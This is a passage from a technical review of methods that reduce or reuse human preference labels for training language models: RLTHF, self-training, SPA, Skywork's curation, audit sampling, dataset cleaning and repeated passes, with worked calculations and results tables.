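| Model-made only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Model-made, plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. RLTHF's lead over random human labels is fairly clear, particularly on HH-RLHF. Its lead of about 2 points over the full set of human labels is close to what chance could produce, so it is safer to say RLTHF matched them. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training.

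They also tested which parts of the procedure matter, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels and running five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy | Reddit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without back-off or amplification | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full procedure | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, five rounds of filtering and reversing barely changed the accuracy, because the reward model had no information beyond what it had learned from GPT-4o mini. More surprisingly, adding human labels helped little more without the two settings that keep the model-made labels from outweighing them. Too much amplification also hurt, as eight copies of each label did worse than an intermediate number.

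Labelling in several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than labelling everything at once, but splitting the same budget into smaller batches had no clear benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches. This would suit human annotators much better than Asghari and colleagues' method, which updates every 64 labels.

### What served as the human label

Xu and colleagues used existing human labels from HH-RLHF and OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and collected no new ones for these experiments. They trained a reward model on the complete set of human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data. The altered datasets supplied the "human" answers in all the main experiments, including the all-human baseline.

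The simulated annotator was therefore in effect a reward model. Its labels followed one consistent scoring rule, which another reward model can learn much more easily than the answers of many different people.

This explains the 90% accuracy. A reward model should not be able to predict the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers that often, because Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. With the original labels, the reward models in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reached only 68% to 71% accuracy on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, even when trained on all the labels in the paper's reward-model data.

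A rough calculation puts the results on the same scale. Suppose that reversals affected 25% of the test labels and that RLTHF's remaining errors have nothing to do with which ones. A reward model that agrees with 90% of the altered labels would then agree with this share of the originals:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

By the same calculation, GPT-4o's starting accuracy of 74.7% becomes about 62%. The improvement on HH-RLHF would then be about 8 points instead of 15. That is still a large gain, and the resulting accuracy of about 70% is close to what Huang and colleagues' reward models achieved with full human labelling.

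However, the calculation corrects only the test score. During training, RLTHF still took its answers from the altered labels, and real annotators would be less consistent. If their answers matched the altered labels 75% of the time, 25 of the 100 human labels in each round would be wrong, and amplification would turn them into 100 wrong examples. The number could be higher, because the procedure sends people the difficult pairs. Having three people vote on each pair would raise the 75% to 84% if their mistakes were independent, but 600 pairs would then need 1,800 labels.

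Xu and colleagues altered the labels because both datasets contain many mistakes, which tend to fall among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The original labels would therefore have penalised RLTHF for the annotators' errors. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, also describes reversed preferences as ubiquitous in human feedback. On HH-RLHF, DPO reached a win rate of 55.7% with the altered labels and 51.0% with the originals, which suggests the changes removed more mistakes than they added. On the summaries the difference was only 0.8 points. Some of the reversed labels probably reflected real differences in taste.

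Altering the labels also required the entire human-labelled dataset, which a team trying to label only 6% of its data would not have. The experiments therefore show that RLTHF can recover a consistent set of preferences from a small share of the answers, but not that 600 labels from ordinary annotators can replace 10,000.

### Spreading a small set of human labels

In self-training, people rather than a general-purpose language model label a small seed set. A model trained on that set labels more data, then trains on its own labels. This can work if the model's confident predictions are more accurate than its average ones, because training on them lets it apply what it learned from the seed set to a wider range of text.

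**Self-evolved reward learning (SER).** Huang and colleagues train a reward model on a random 15% of the labels available for reward modelling, then use it to estimate the probability that each remaining answer is good. SER first keeps pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs meet this condition, it keeps those whose scores differ by more than 0.3. For example, a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.6 fails the first test but passes the second. SER then retrains the reward model on the selected pairs and repeats the process until too few pass either test.

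The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the stored human choices.

| Dataset and model | Seed labels only | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 59.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Reddit, Llama 3 8B | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
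| Reddit, Llama 2 13B | 63.2% | 69.2% | 71.3% |

Self-training closed most of the gap to full labelling, and Mistral ended slightly more accurate than with full labelling. But the starting accuracies were surprisingly low. Mistral was only 6 points above chance after training on the HH-RLHF seed set of about 11,500 labels. Self-training might have added much less to a better-trained seed model. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the seed labels alone gave Llama 3 the same accuracy as the full dataset.

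SER also uses more human choices than the 15% in its seed set. Before reward modelling, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred responses from another 30% of the dataset. For every 10,000 pairs, this step uses 3,000 human choices and the seed set adds 975. The fully labelled comparison uses 9,500, so SER saves about 58% of the human choices, not 85%. A team that already had good demonstrations could avoid some of this extra labelling.

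Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes only that the reward model's confident predictions are right more than half of the time, which is too weak to guarantee the result. A model that is right 70% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when confident meets this condition, yet it learns from labels that are less accurate than its own average. In practice, one model got worse in the second round. They acknowledge that SER still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

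*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPA, a method that needs no separate reward model. It starts with an SFT version of Mistral-7B and trains it with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3% of the dataset. The model then writes two responses to each new prompt, and SPA labels the one with the higher DPO-implied reward as preferred, using the original SFT model as the reference. If training has made response A about 150 times as likely as it was and left the probability of B unchanged, then with β at 0.1, A has a 62% chance of being preferred and gets the label. The model trains on these labels with DPO before the next round. The three rounds use 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

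Some of these labels will be wrong, so for the least confident 10% of pairs SPA uses the loss −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the label. This loss penalizes values of p close to 1. SPA identifies the doubtful pairs by estimating what a more strongly trained version of the model would predict. These precautions added about 1 point to the final win rate, so most of the improvement came from the extra rounds of labelling and training.

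SPA reached a length-corrected win rate of 15.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the seed labels alone and 11.8% for a similar model trained on all of UltraFeedback. That last comparison favours SPA, because SPA trains on fresh responses and the other model had only stored ones. But SPA also beat a version that reached 11.9% using fresh responses labelled by PairRM, a model trained on about 500,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest that SPA did better because its labels come from a model that keeps updating, while PairRM stays fixed.

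The method can also reinforce a model's flaws. The average response grew from 901 characters before preference training to 2,749 after two rounds. For the stronger model, Llama-3-8B, the ordinary win rate was 34.8% with SPA and 25.4% with DPO on the seed labels, but correcting for length reduced these to 25.0% and 24.2%, removing almost all of the gain. In a separate test, Mistral got worse at mathematics and hardly improved at coding.

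Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. The 3.3% is therefore a share of GPT-4's judgements, and the experiment does not show how well SPA would work with labels from people. Some methods use no human labellers. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), for example, labels pairs by comparing the probabilities that a well-aligned model and a weaker one assign to each response.

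In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Most of the data was synthetic and the labels varied in quality, so they used a smaller set of labels checked by live annotators to help decide which of the rest to trust.

The first stage took eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of these pairs, using search engines and language models where necessary. Liu and colleagues then tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs to find where it made mistakes. They retrieved up to eight similar, unchecked pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it got right with probability p. That gives four similar pairs if p is 0.6 and one if p is 0.95.

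Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using prompts that included similar examples checked by people. A person's judgement on one pair could therefore influence the labels on many others.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. Liu and colleagues kept an existing label if the reward model gave it more than a 50% chance of being right. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again. They also trained a second reward model on only the human-checked labels and used it as a further filter.

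They kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 points on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. People checked only part of the first million or so pairs, which amounts to under 3% of the original 40 million.

In a single round, Liu and colleagues compared human filtering of new pairs with filtering by language models alone. The models' filtering raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

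The improvement from human labels depended heavily on what information and tools the annotators had. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user probably wanted, and by 3.2 points when they had the full instructions and tools. Judging the value of human labels therefore requires knowing how people made them, as well as how many there are.

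Annotators also gave priority to objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not judge, which is quite different from giving people the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues found that language models were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding, where few annotators were experts. A pair that is difficult for a model may need a specialist or an automatic check, and an ordinary annotator could make its label worse.

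### Confident mistakes and audit samples

People never see the mistakes that the model makes confidently. RLTHF keeps the labels before the elbow and reverses those beyond the reflection point, and people don't label either group. SER and SPA involve no people after the seed set. Skywork's second stage keeps every label that its reward model rates as more likely right than wrong, unless another automatic filter removes it.

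These methods find errors by looking for labels that do not fit the rest, so they can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4o always prefers the more self-assured of two medical answers, even when the other rightly tells the user to see a doctor. The reward model would learn the same preference and give these pairs large positive gaps, so RLTHF would treat them as some of its best data. Every new round would reinforce the mistake. A test set labelled by GPT-4o would not reveal it, because those labels would contain the same mistake.

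As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check less than 0.1% of the data before the first round, drawn from the pairs before the elbow. This check is meant to reveal a badly written prompt, and it can, but in a dataset of 10,000 it covers fewer than ten pairs. Even if people agreed with the model on ten out of ten, the true error rate among the pairs before the elbow could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

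A random audit sample gives a much better estimate. After the final labelling, the team draws pairs at random from all those that nobody has judged, including the ones with reversed labels. People then label them without seeing the model's choice or its confidence. If they disagree with the model on a share p of n pairs, the estimated disagreement rate across all the unjudged pairs is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

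In the example of 10,000 pairs, 9,400 have no human label. If people audit 400 of these and disagree with the model on 40, the estimated disagreement rate is 10%, give or take 3 points. The audit costs $268 at $0.67 per label and raises the human share from 6% to 10%. The same audit would be just as precise for a larger dataset, so with 160,000 pairs people would need to check only 0.25% of the data.

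People sometimes disagree with each other, so a model that disagrees with a person is not always wrong. If two people label each audited pair, the team can compare how often the model agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. If the two people agree 75% of the time and the model agrees with each of them 74% of the time, its labels are about as good as another person's. If the model agrees with them only 65% of the time, its labels are worse than a person's. The second set of labels would cost another $268.

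The overall disagreement rate can hide serious errors on one subject. If medical questions make up 5% of the data, a sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of them, and getting every one wrong would add only 5 percentage points to the rate. The team should therefore read the disagreements to look for patterns, and take a separate, larger sample of any subject where mistakes could be dangerous. These checks can still miss very rare errors, since a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no examples of an error that affects one pair in a thousand.

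The team should keep the audited pairs out of training until it has finished measuring. If it then corrects the labels and trains on them, it needs a new random sample for the next audit, because the model has learned from the old one. With self-training, each round is worth auditing before the next begins, so that people can catch mistakes before the model learns from them again.

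## Reusing labels and demonstrations already collected

Existing human labels, whether from a team's own earlier projects or from public datasets such as HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, cost almost nothing to reuse. Reusing them saves labour only if the old judgements still improve the new model, and how much they improve it depends on whether they are rankings, demonstrations or stored comparisons.

### Many comparisons from one ranking

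When a contractor ranked nine responses for InstructGPT, the ranking gave labels for 36 pairs. Labelling those pairs separately would have meant reading 72 responses instead of nine. But nine responses have only 9!, or 362,880, possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5, bits of information, while separate labels on 36 unrelated pairs could carry 36 bits. One mistake in a ranking can also make several labels wrong. For example, if a contractor puts the best response last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

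Each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so shuffling them shows the reward model every response eight times in one pass. OpenAI avoided the resulting overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step and averaging their losses:

L = −[2 / (K(K−1))] Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here K is the number of responses, and the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The average gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, and the reward model needs to process each response only once.

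The Plackett-Luce formula avoids overlapping pairs altogether. It extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(order) = Πᵢ [ exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp(rⱼ) ]

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, fit a reward model to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response and then of the best among those left. A ranking of nine responses therefore counts as eight choices. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a 67% chance of being chosen first, and the middle one then has a 73% chance of being chosen over the last. The probability of the whole order is the product of the two, 49%.

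For DPO, some of the 36 pairs are probably much more useful than others. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses of different quality for each UltraFeedback prompt and trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that had only been through SFT. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 36.5% when the best response was preferred and the worst rejected. Rejecting the second-best response instead lowered it to 33.6%, and preferring the fourth-best over the worst lowered it to 25.8%. Widening the gap in quality while keeping the preferred responses identical raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

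These results support the suspicion that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the size of the gap between the two responses. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also got their best results when the preferred response scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, and when the rejected one scored 2 or 3 points lower. A team with old rankings could therefore start with pairs that combine the top response with a middling one. Language models supplied the quality scores in both studies.

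### Demonstrations as preference data

A demonstration can become a preference pair without further human work. Developers give the same prompt to the model, label the person's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected, and train on the pair. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) argues that learning a reward from demonstrations in a similar way improves on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, because SFT trains the model on good answers without contrasting them with its own.

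Pan and colleagues find that the contrast adds very little if the team uses DPO and keeps generating the rejected answers with the current model. For each pair, DPO changes the model in the direction

β · w · [ ∇ log π(person's answer) − ∇ log π(model's answer) ]

where w is the weight that DPO gives the pair. It starts at ½ and stays close to ½ if β is small. The second gradient averages to zero over the model's own responses, because probabilities must sum to one and making some responses more likely makes others less likely. That leaves mainly the first gradient, which is the one SFT uses, plus a pull towards the reference model.

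The experiment agrees with the theory. With the best available response to each UltraFeedback prompt as the demonstration, further SFT raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, and DPO against the model's own responses raised it to 37.6%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the two methods reached 18.7% and 19.0%.

He et al. tried something similar with the same starting model, pairing high-scoring responses from other models with low-scoring ones that the SFT model had written before DPO training. The trained model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, down from 16.9 before training. When the training data contained the same share of the model's own responses, but as both preferred and rejected examples, the average rose to 29.4. He et al. suggest that in the first case the model learned to recognise its own responses, and DPO then suppressed them.

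The difference probably comes from when the model wrote the rejected answers. The second gradient averages to zero only for answers from the current model. If the rejected answers stay fixed while the model changes, training keeps pushing the model away from its earlier answers, whether or not they were bad. A team that turns demonstrations into pairs should therefore regenerate the rejected answers regularly or run more SFT, which needs no rejected answers and did almost as well.

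The method also assumes that the person's answer is better than the model's. This was a safe assumption for early models, but a current model may write a better answer than a hurried contractor did several years ago. Training on that pair would then teach the model the wrong preference.

### Why an old comparison may teach a new model little

Suppose a stored label records that a labeller compared two summaries of a Reddit post about a first date and preferred the one that mentioned the beach. The label is correct, but it is no use for improving a new model whose summaries always mention the beach, the cycling and the nerves. Training on this comparison with DPO would even make the model more likely to write the better of the two old summaries, although its own are better than both.

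Old responses can also be so unlike the new model's writing that training on them barely affects what it writes. Pan and colleagues show that the ideal result of DPO is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ]^(1/β)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of response y among the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. If y is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones and β is 0.1, DPO multiplies its starting probability by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A response that began at one in a trillion would rise only to about one in a billion, so the model would almost never write it. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response is missing from the data. This doesn't hold exactly for a real network, where training on one response also affects similar ones, but it explains why the old data needs to contain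 some responses as good as those the team wants.

### Conflicting results on old and new responses

Sun and colleagues found in the first round that old responses suited some models and new ones others. They also tested using one after the other. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate after two rounds of DPO. "Old" means UltraFeedback's stored responses, and "new" means responses from the model at the start of the round.

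| Model | Before training | Old, then old | Old, then new | New, then old | New, then new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

For Zephyr, starting with old responses and then switching to new ones gave by far the best result, and using only new ones gave the worst. To find out why, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's. This supports their idea that variety matters early in training and quality matters later.

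Using both kinds at once may be better still. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained two models on the same number of pairs from old responses, new responses, or an equal mix. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates:

| Model and dataset | Old | New | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
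| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mix of old and new responses did best in every comparison. Li and Khashabi report an average advantage of 6.03 points, but this matches the results for Tülu alone, and the same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 points. Whether old or new responses were better depended on the task. For Llama, new responses were better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while old ones were better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The old responses came from many models, which may help when a request has many good answers.

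He and colleagues found a smaller advantage from mixing. Averaged across several benchmarks, pairs with one response from the model and one from another model beat purely old pairs by 1.38 points and purely new pairs by 2.56. Mixing added only 0.65 points when they applied it to a dataset they had already improved in other ways.

Pan and colleagues kept most of the old data and added only 10% or 20% of pairs with new rejected responses. Adding 10% raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Going to 20% brought no further gain in either case. New responses therefore did not make up for poor preferred responses in the old data.

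In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found evidence that favours new responses, but it is less decisive than they suggest. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven languages, either on its own responses or on those of aya-3B, a model a third of its size. When they trained it on all the languages together, its own responses raised benchmark scores by an average of 0.4 points and aya-3B's by 0.2. In Danish and Italian, aya-3B's responses did better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters, not their quality, but the smaller model probably also wrote worse responses, so the experiment can't separate the two.

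Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears if the main factor is which source has the better preferred responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote better answers than most of those in UltraFeedback, and it gained most from training on its own. In He and colleagues' experiment, Tülu 3 8B SFT was weaker than many of the models that supplied the old responses, and training only on old data worked better than training only on new data. Variety explains some of the remaining disagreement, including the result from Zephyr's first round.

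### When to reuse, mix or collect afresh

Sun and colleagues offer a test for choosing between old and new data before training. For each prompt in a sample, the current model writes two responses, and a judge compares each with both stored responses. If the new responses win fewer than half of these comparisons, the model should train on the old data. Phi-2 won 23% at the start, Zephyr 40% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 62%, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each. After a round of training on old data, Zephyr won 66%, and new responses were better for it in the next round.

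The test failed once. Zephyr won 58% after a round on its own responses, yet gained more from old data (8.5 points) than from new (5.5). A result slightly above 50% is therefore weak evidence for abandoning the old labels. Together with the experiments on mixing, this suggests the following rule:

| Share won by the new model's responses | What to do |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Train on the old comparisons, then test again |
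| 50% to about 80% | Use half old and half new comparisons |
| Over about 80% | Collect new comparisons, and reuse only the old prompts |

The 50% line comes from Sun and colleagues. The 80% line is a judgement, based on the idea that a model has little to learn from responses it nearly always beats. People can judge the responses with one comparison per prompt. At $0.67 each, 200 comparisons cost $134 and give a margin of error of about 7 points. For mathematics and coding, fresh responses are usually better even at lower scores, because a program can often check the answers and so label them without human work.

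Reusing labels for half of 10,000 comparisons leaves 5,000 to label, which cuts the human cost from $6,700 to $3,350. This works only if the old pairs stay intact, because pairing an old response with a new one, as in He and colleagues' experiment, requires a fresh judgement. Datasets that rate each response separately, such as HelpSteer2, are more convenient for such mixed pairs because an annotator has to rate only the new response. The new ratings must follow the same standards as the old ones.

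None of these studies used people to judge the new responses. In each, a single model could judge old and new responses by the same standard. A team that mixes labels from different years and vendors cannot assume that its labels share one standard.

### Estimating how people would judge a new model

Old human choices can also help to evaluate a new model before anybody reads its responses. Bhargava and colleagues estimate how often a model's first response would be the one people prefer, using choices people made between an older model's responses. Comparisons that the new model would produce more often than the old one get more weight. For pairs of responses, the estimate is

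V = (1/n) Σₜ [ q(Sₜ) / q₀(Sₜ) ] · π(aₜ | Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the pair of responses people saw in comparison t, and q₀ and q are the probabilities that the old and new models, respectively, would produce that pair. People chose response aₜ, and π(aₜ | Sₜ) is the new model's probability of writing aₜ divided by the sum of its probabilities of writing each response in the pair.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The old model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new model gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Each model draws two different answers. The old model produces A and B together with probability 0.5 × 0.25/0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5/0.75, or 0.417. For the new model the figure is 0.167, so this pair gets a weight of 0.4. People have made 12 comparisons:

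| Pair | People's choice | Number | Weight | π(choice) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A and C | C | 4 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| A and C | A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B and C | C | 2 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

The contributions total 7.33, and dividing by 12 gives an estimate of 61% for the new model. The same calculation gives 53% for the old one. But almost half of the 7.33 comes from the two comparisons of B and C. If people had chosen B in one of them, the estimate would have been 54%.

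This problem becomes severe with long responses. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old model does, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few comparisons could then dominate the estimate. Bhargava and colleagues limit the problem by considering only a short, fixed list of responses to each prompt.

Another option, the direct method, is to train a reward model on the old choices and let it judge the new model's responses. It works with any response, but it inherits the reward model's mistakes. The doubly robust method combines the two by correcting the reward model's estimate with its weighted errors on the old comparisons:

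V = V(reward model) + (1/n) Σₜ weightₜ · (observedₜ − predictedₜ)

This method is accurate on average if either the reward model or the weights are right. In simulations with seven possible responses per prompt, a version of it was always among the best at ranking models.

Bhargava and colleagues also tested the methods on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses, using Phi-3 as the old model and blends of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the new one. Weighting whole sets of responses, as in the formula above, worked best when each set had more than two. With only two, the direct method did well, because most of the choices were close to even, so a constant guess of 50% was hard to beat. GPT-4 made Nectar's rankings, so the experiment did not test the methods on human choices.

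The estimate is also narrower than an ordinary win rate. It measures whether a model favours the answers people prefer, not how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the old model's. A team could use it to drop weak candidates early, but should still pay people to compare the finalists.

### Cleaning old comparisons

Old datasets contain mistakes, and a team can look for them automatically before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to do this on four datasets. Some use a language model to judge each pair of responses again, some use reward model scores, and others use the prompt or how hard the response is to predict. Each method then removes the suspicious pairs or, in some versions, reverses their labels.

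The most reliable method checked each pair's label against a committee of six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them disagreed with the label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to responses from Llama-3-8B after DPO on each version of the data.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspicious pairs removed | Suspicious labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
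| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised this score on all four datasets. Reversing labels helped on HH-RLHF but hurt on the other three. It also helped when Xu and colleagues altered HH-RLHF for RLTHF. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had marked and found many poor prompts, such as simple greetings or requests to describe products without giving any information about them. Reversing the label can't repair such a pair, and in some cases the original label was right.

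Cleaning is less useful for data that has already been carefully checked. On HelpSteer2, where reviewers had gone over every annotation, eight of the 13 methods lowered the score. When Yeh and Li repeated majority-vote removal with five base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered the score in five of the ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Removing too much data can also hurt, and for two methods that let the user set the share to remove, Yeh and Li found that 20% to 30% generally worked best.

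Reward models selected which labels to keep, and another reward model scored the result, so some of the gain may reflect biases that reward models share. GPT-4o also rated the cleaned version as good or better in 65% to 77% of cases with Llama-3-8B, but it judged only 200 prompts per dataset, and these figures are higher than ordinary win rates because they include ties. Nobody knows the correct label for most of the pairs, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many good labels the committee threw out. Some of the discarded labels may have recorded a reasonable minority opinion. If the old labels cover questions on which people differ, a team should have people read a sample of the rejected pairs before deleting them.

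### Repeated passes over the same data

The simplest way to reuse data is to train on it more than once, but this works better with demonstrations than with comparisons. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its demonstrations 16 times over. The model's predictions on unseen demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but labellers still preferred responses from versions trained for longer. The reward model overfitted quickly when trained on the comparisons more than once, so OpenAI stopped after one pass.

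Too many passes over the same data early in training can do lasting damage. In *Sample-Efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on its first batch 200 times before continuing normally. The model's mathematics score did not recover, even after it had trained on all the remaining data.

Their method, LoRR, allows several passes by partly undoing the previous training before each one:

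θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Here θ stands for the model's current parameters and θ₀ for its original ones. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and reset only some of the model's layers, moving the parameters in those layers halfway back to their original values. In every pass, the model generates new responses to the same prompts, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. LoRR also uses more of the original data and gives SFT more weight in later passes. By the third pass, half of the pairs come from the original dataset, and SFT makes up half of the loss.

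LoRR combined with DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on six mathematics tests from 25.6 to 28.4, using three passes over 8,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO reached 26.1, and three rounds of DPO with new responses reached 27.2. One of the six tests, AIME 2024, is so small that one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues report that ten passes become less effective late in training.

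LoRR reuses the prompts, but every pass needs judgements on new responses, so these results don't show that human labels can be used three times. With human judges, three passes would take about three times as much labelling as one. In this experiment a reward model made the extra judgements, and in mathematics a program that checks answers could do the same. Better evidence on reusing stored preferences comes from Kim, Yun and colleagues, who found that three passes over one set of labels did worse than three rounds with new labels. Extra passes over stored labels are worth trying because they need no human work, but a team should stop when results on held-out comparisons get worse.

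### Changed instructions, prompts and permissions

An old label may be correct under instructions that the team no longer uses. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when they made the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A comparison between a helpful answer and a safer one could get opposite labels under the two sets of instructions. Automatic cleaning might treat the old label as a mistake or keep it, depending on what the reward models learned.

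To check whether the labelling standard has changed, a team can have two people relabel a sample of old pairs under its current instructions. If they agree with each other far more often than with the old labels, the standard has probably changed. If most disagreements with the old labels are on one subject, such as medical advice, the team may be able to drop the old labels on that subject and keep the rest.

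The prompts can become outdated too. Conversations in HH-RLHF are much shorter than those in HelpSteer3, and a model won't learn much from either dataset about a new product whose users upload long documents. A team can compare the old prompts with a sample of current requests and collect new labels for the kinds that are missing. Some public data was never a good record of preferences, such as the Reddit votes that made all three of Banerjee and colleagues' models worse.

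Some public datasets, such as HelpSteer2, have licences that allow commercial use, while others, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, do not. If a commercial model wrote the responses, that company's terms may also restrict their use in training competing models. A team's right to reuse its own data depends on its contract with the vendor and the consent of the users who wrote the prompts. The team should store these terms with the labels, along with the version of the instructions, the model that wrote each response and who or what judged it. If a later audit finds that an annotator or model judge made systematic mistakes, the team can use this record to remove the affected labels from every dataset that contains them and identify which models need retraining.

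## Running supervised fine-tuning with an open crowd

For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write demonstrations. Three projects in 2023 and 2024 used much larger groups. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that volunteers wrote through a public website. Databricks, a business software company, asked its own staff to write the data for its Dolly model. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) recruited fluent speakers of languages that are scarce in most training data. The models of that time are now far out of date, but the projects still show how large groups behave when writing training data.

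| Project | Contributors | Output | Reviewers | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Other volunteers, then moderators | Points, levels and leaderboards |
| Dolly (2023) | Staff of a company with 5,000 employees | About 15,000 prompts with answers | Colleagues, who could edit each other's entries | A contest |
| Aya (2024) | 2,997 registered users in 119 countries | 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages | Other speakers of the same language | Points and leaderboards |

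### How the three crowds worked

OpenAssistant split each conversation into small tasks, so a volunteer could do one and leave without wasting anyone's work. The tasks were to write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message for spam and quality, or rank several replies. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that a lottery chose which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, and 10,968 are complete.

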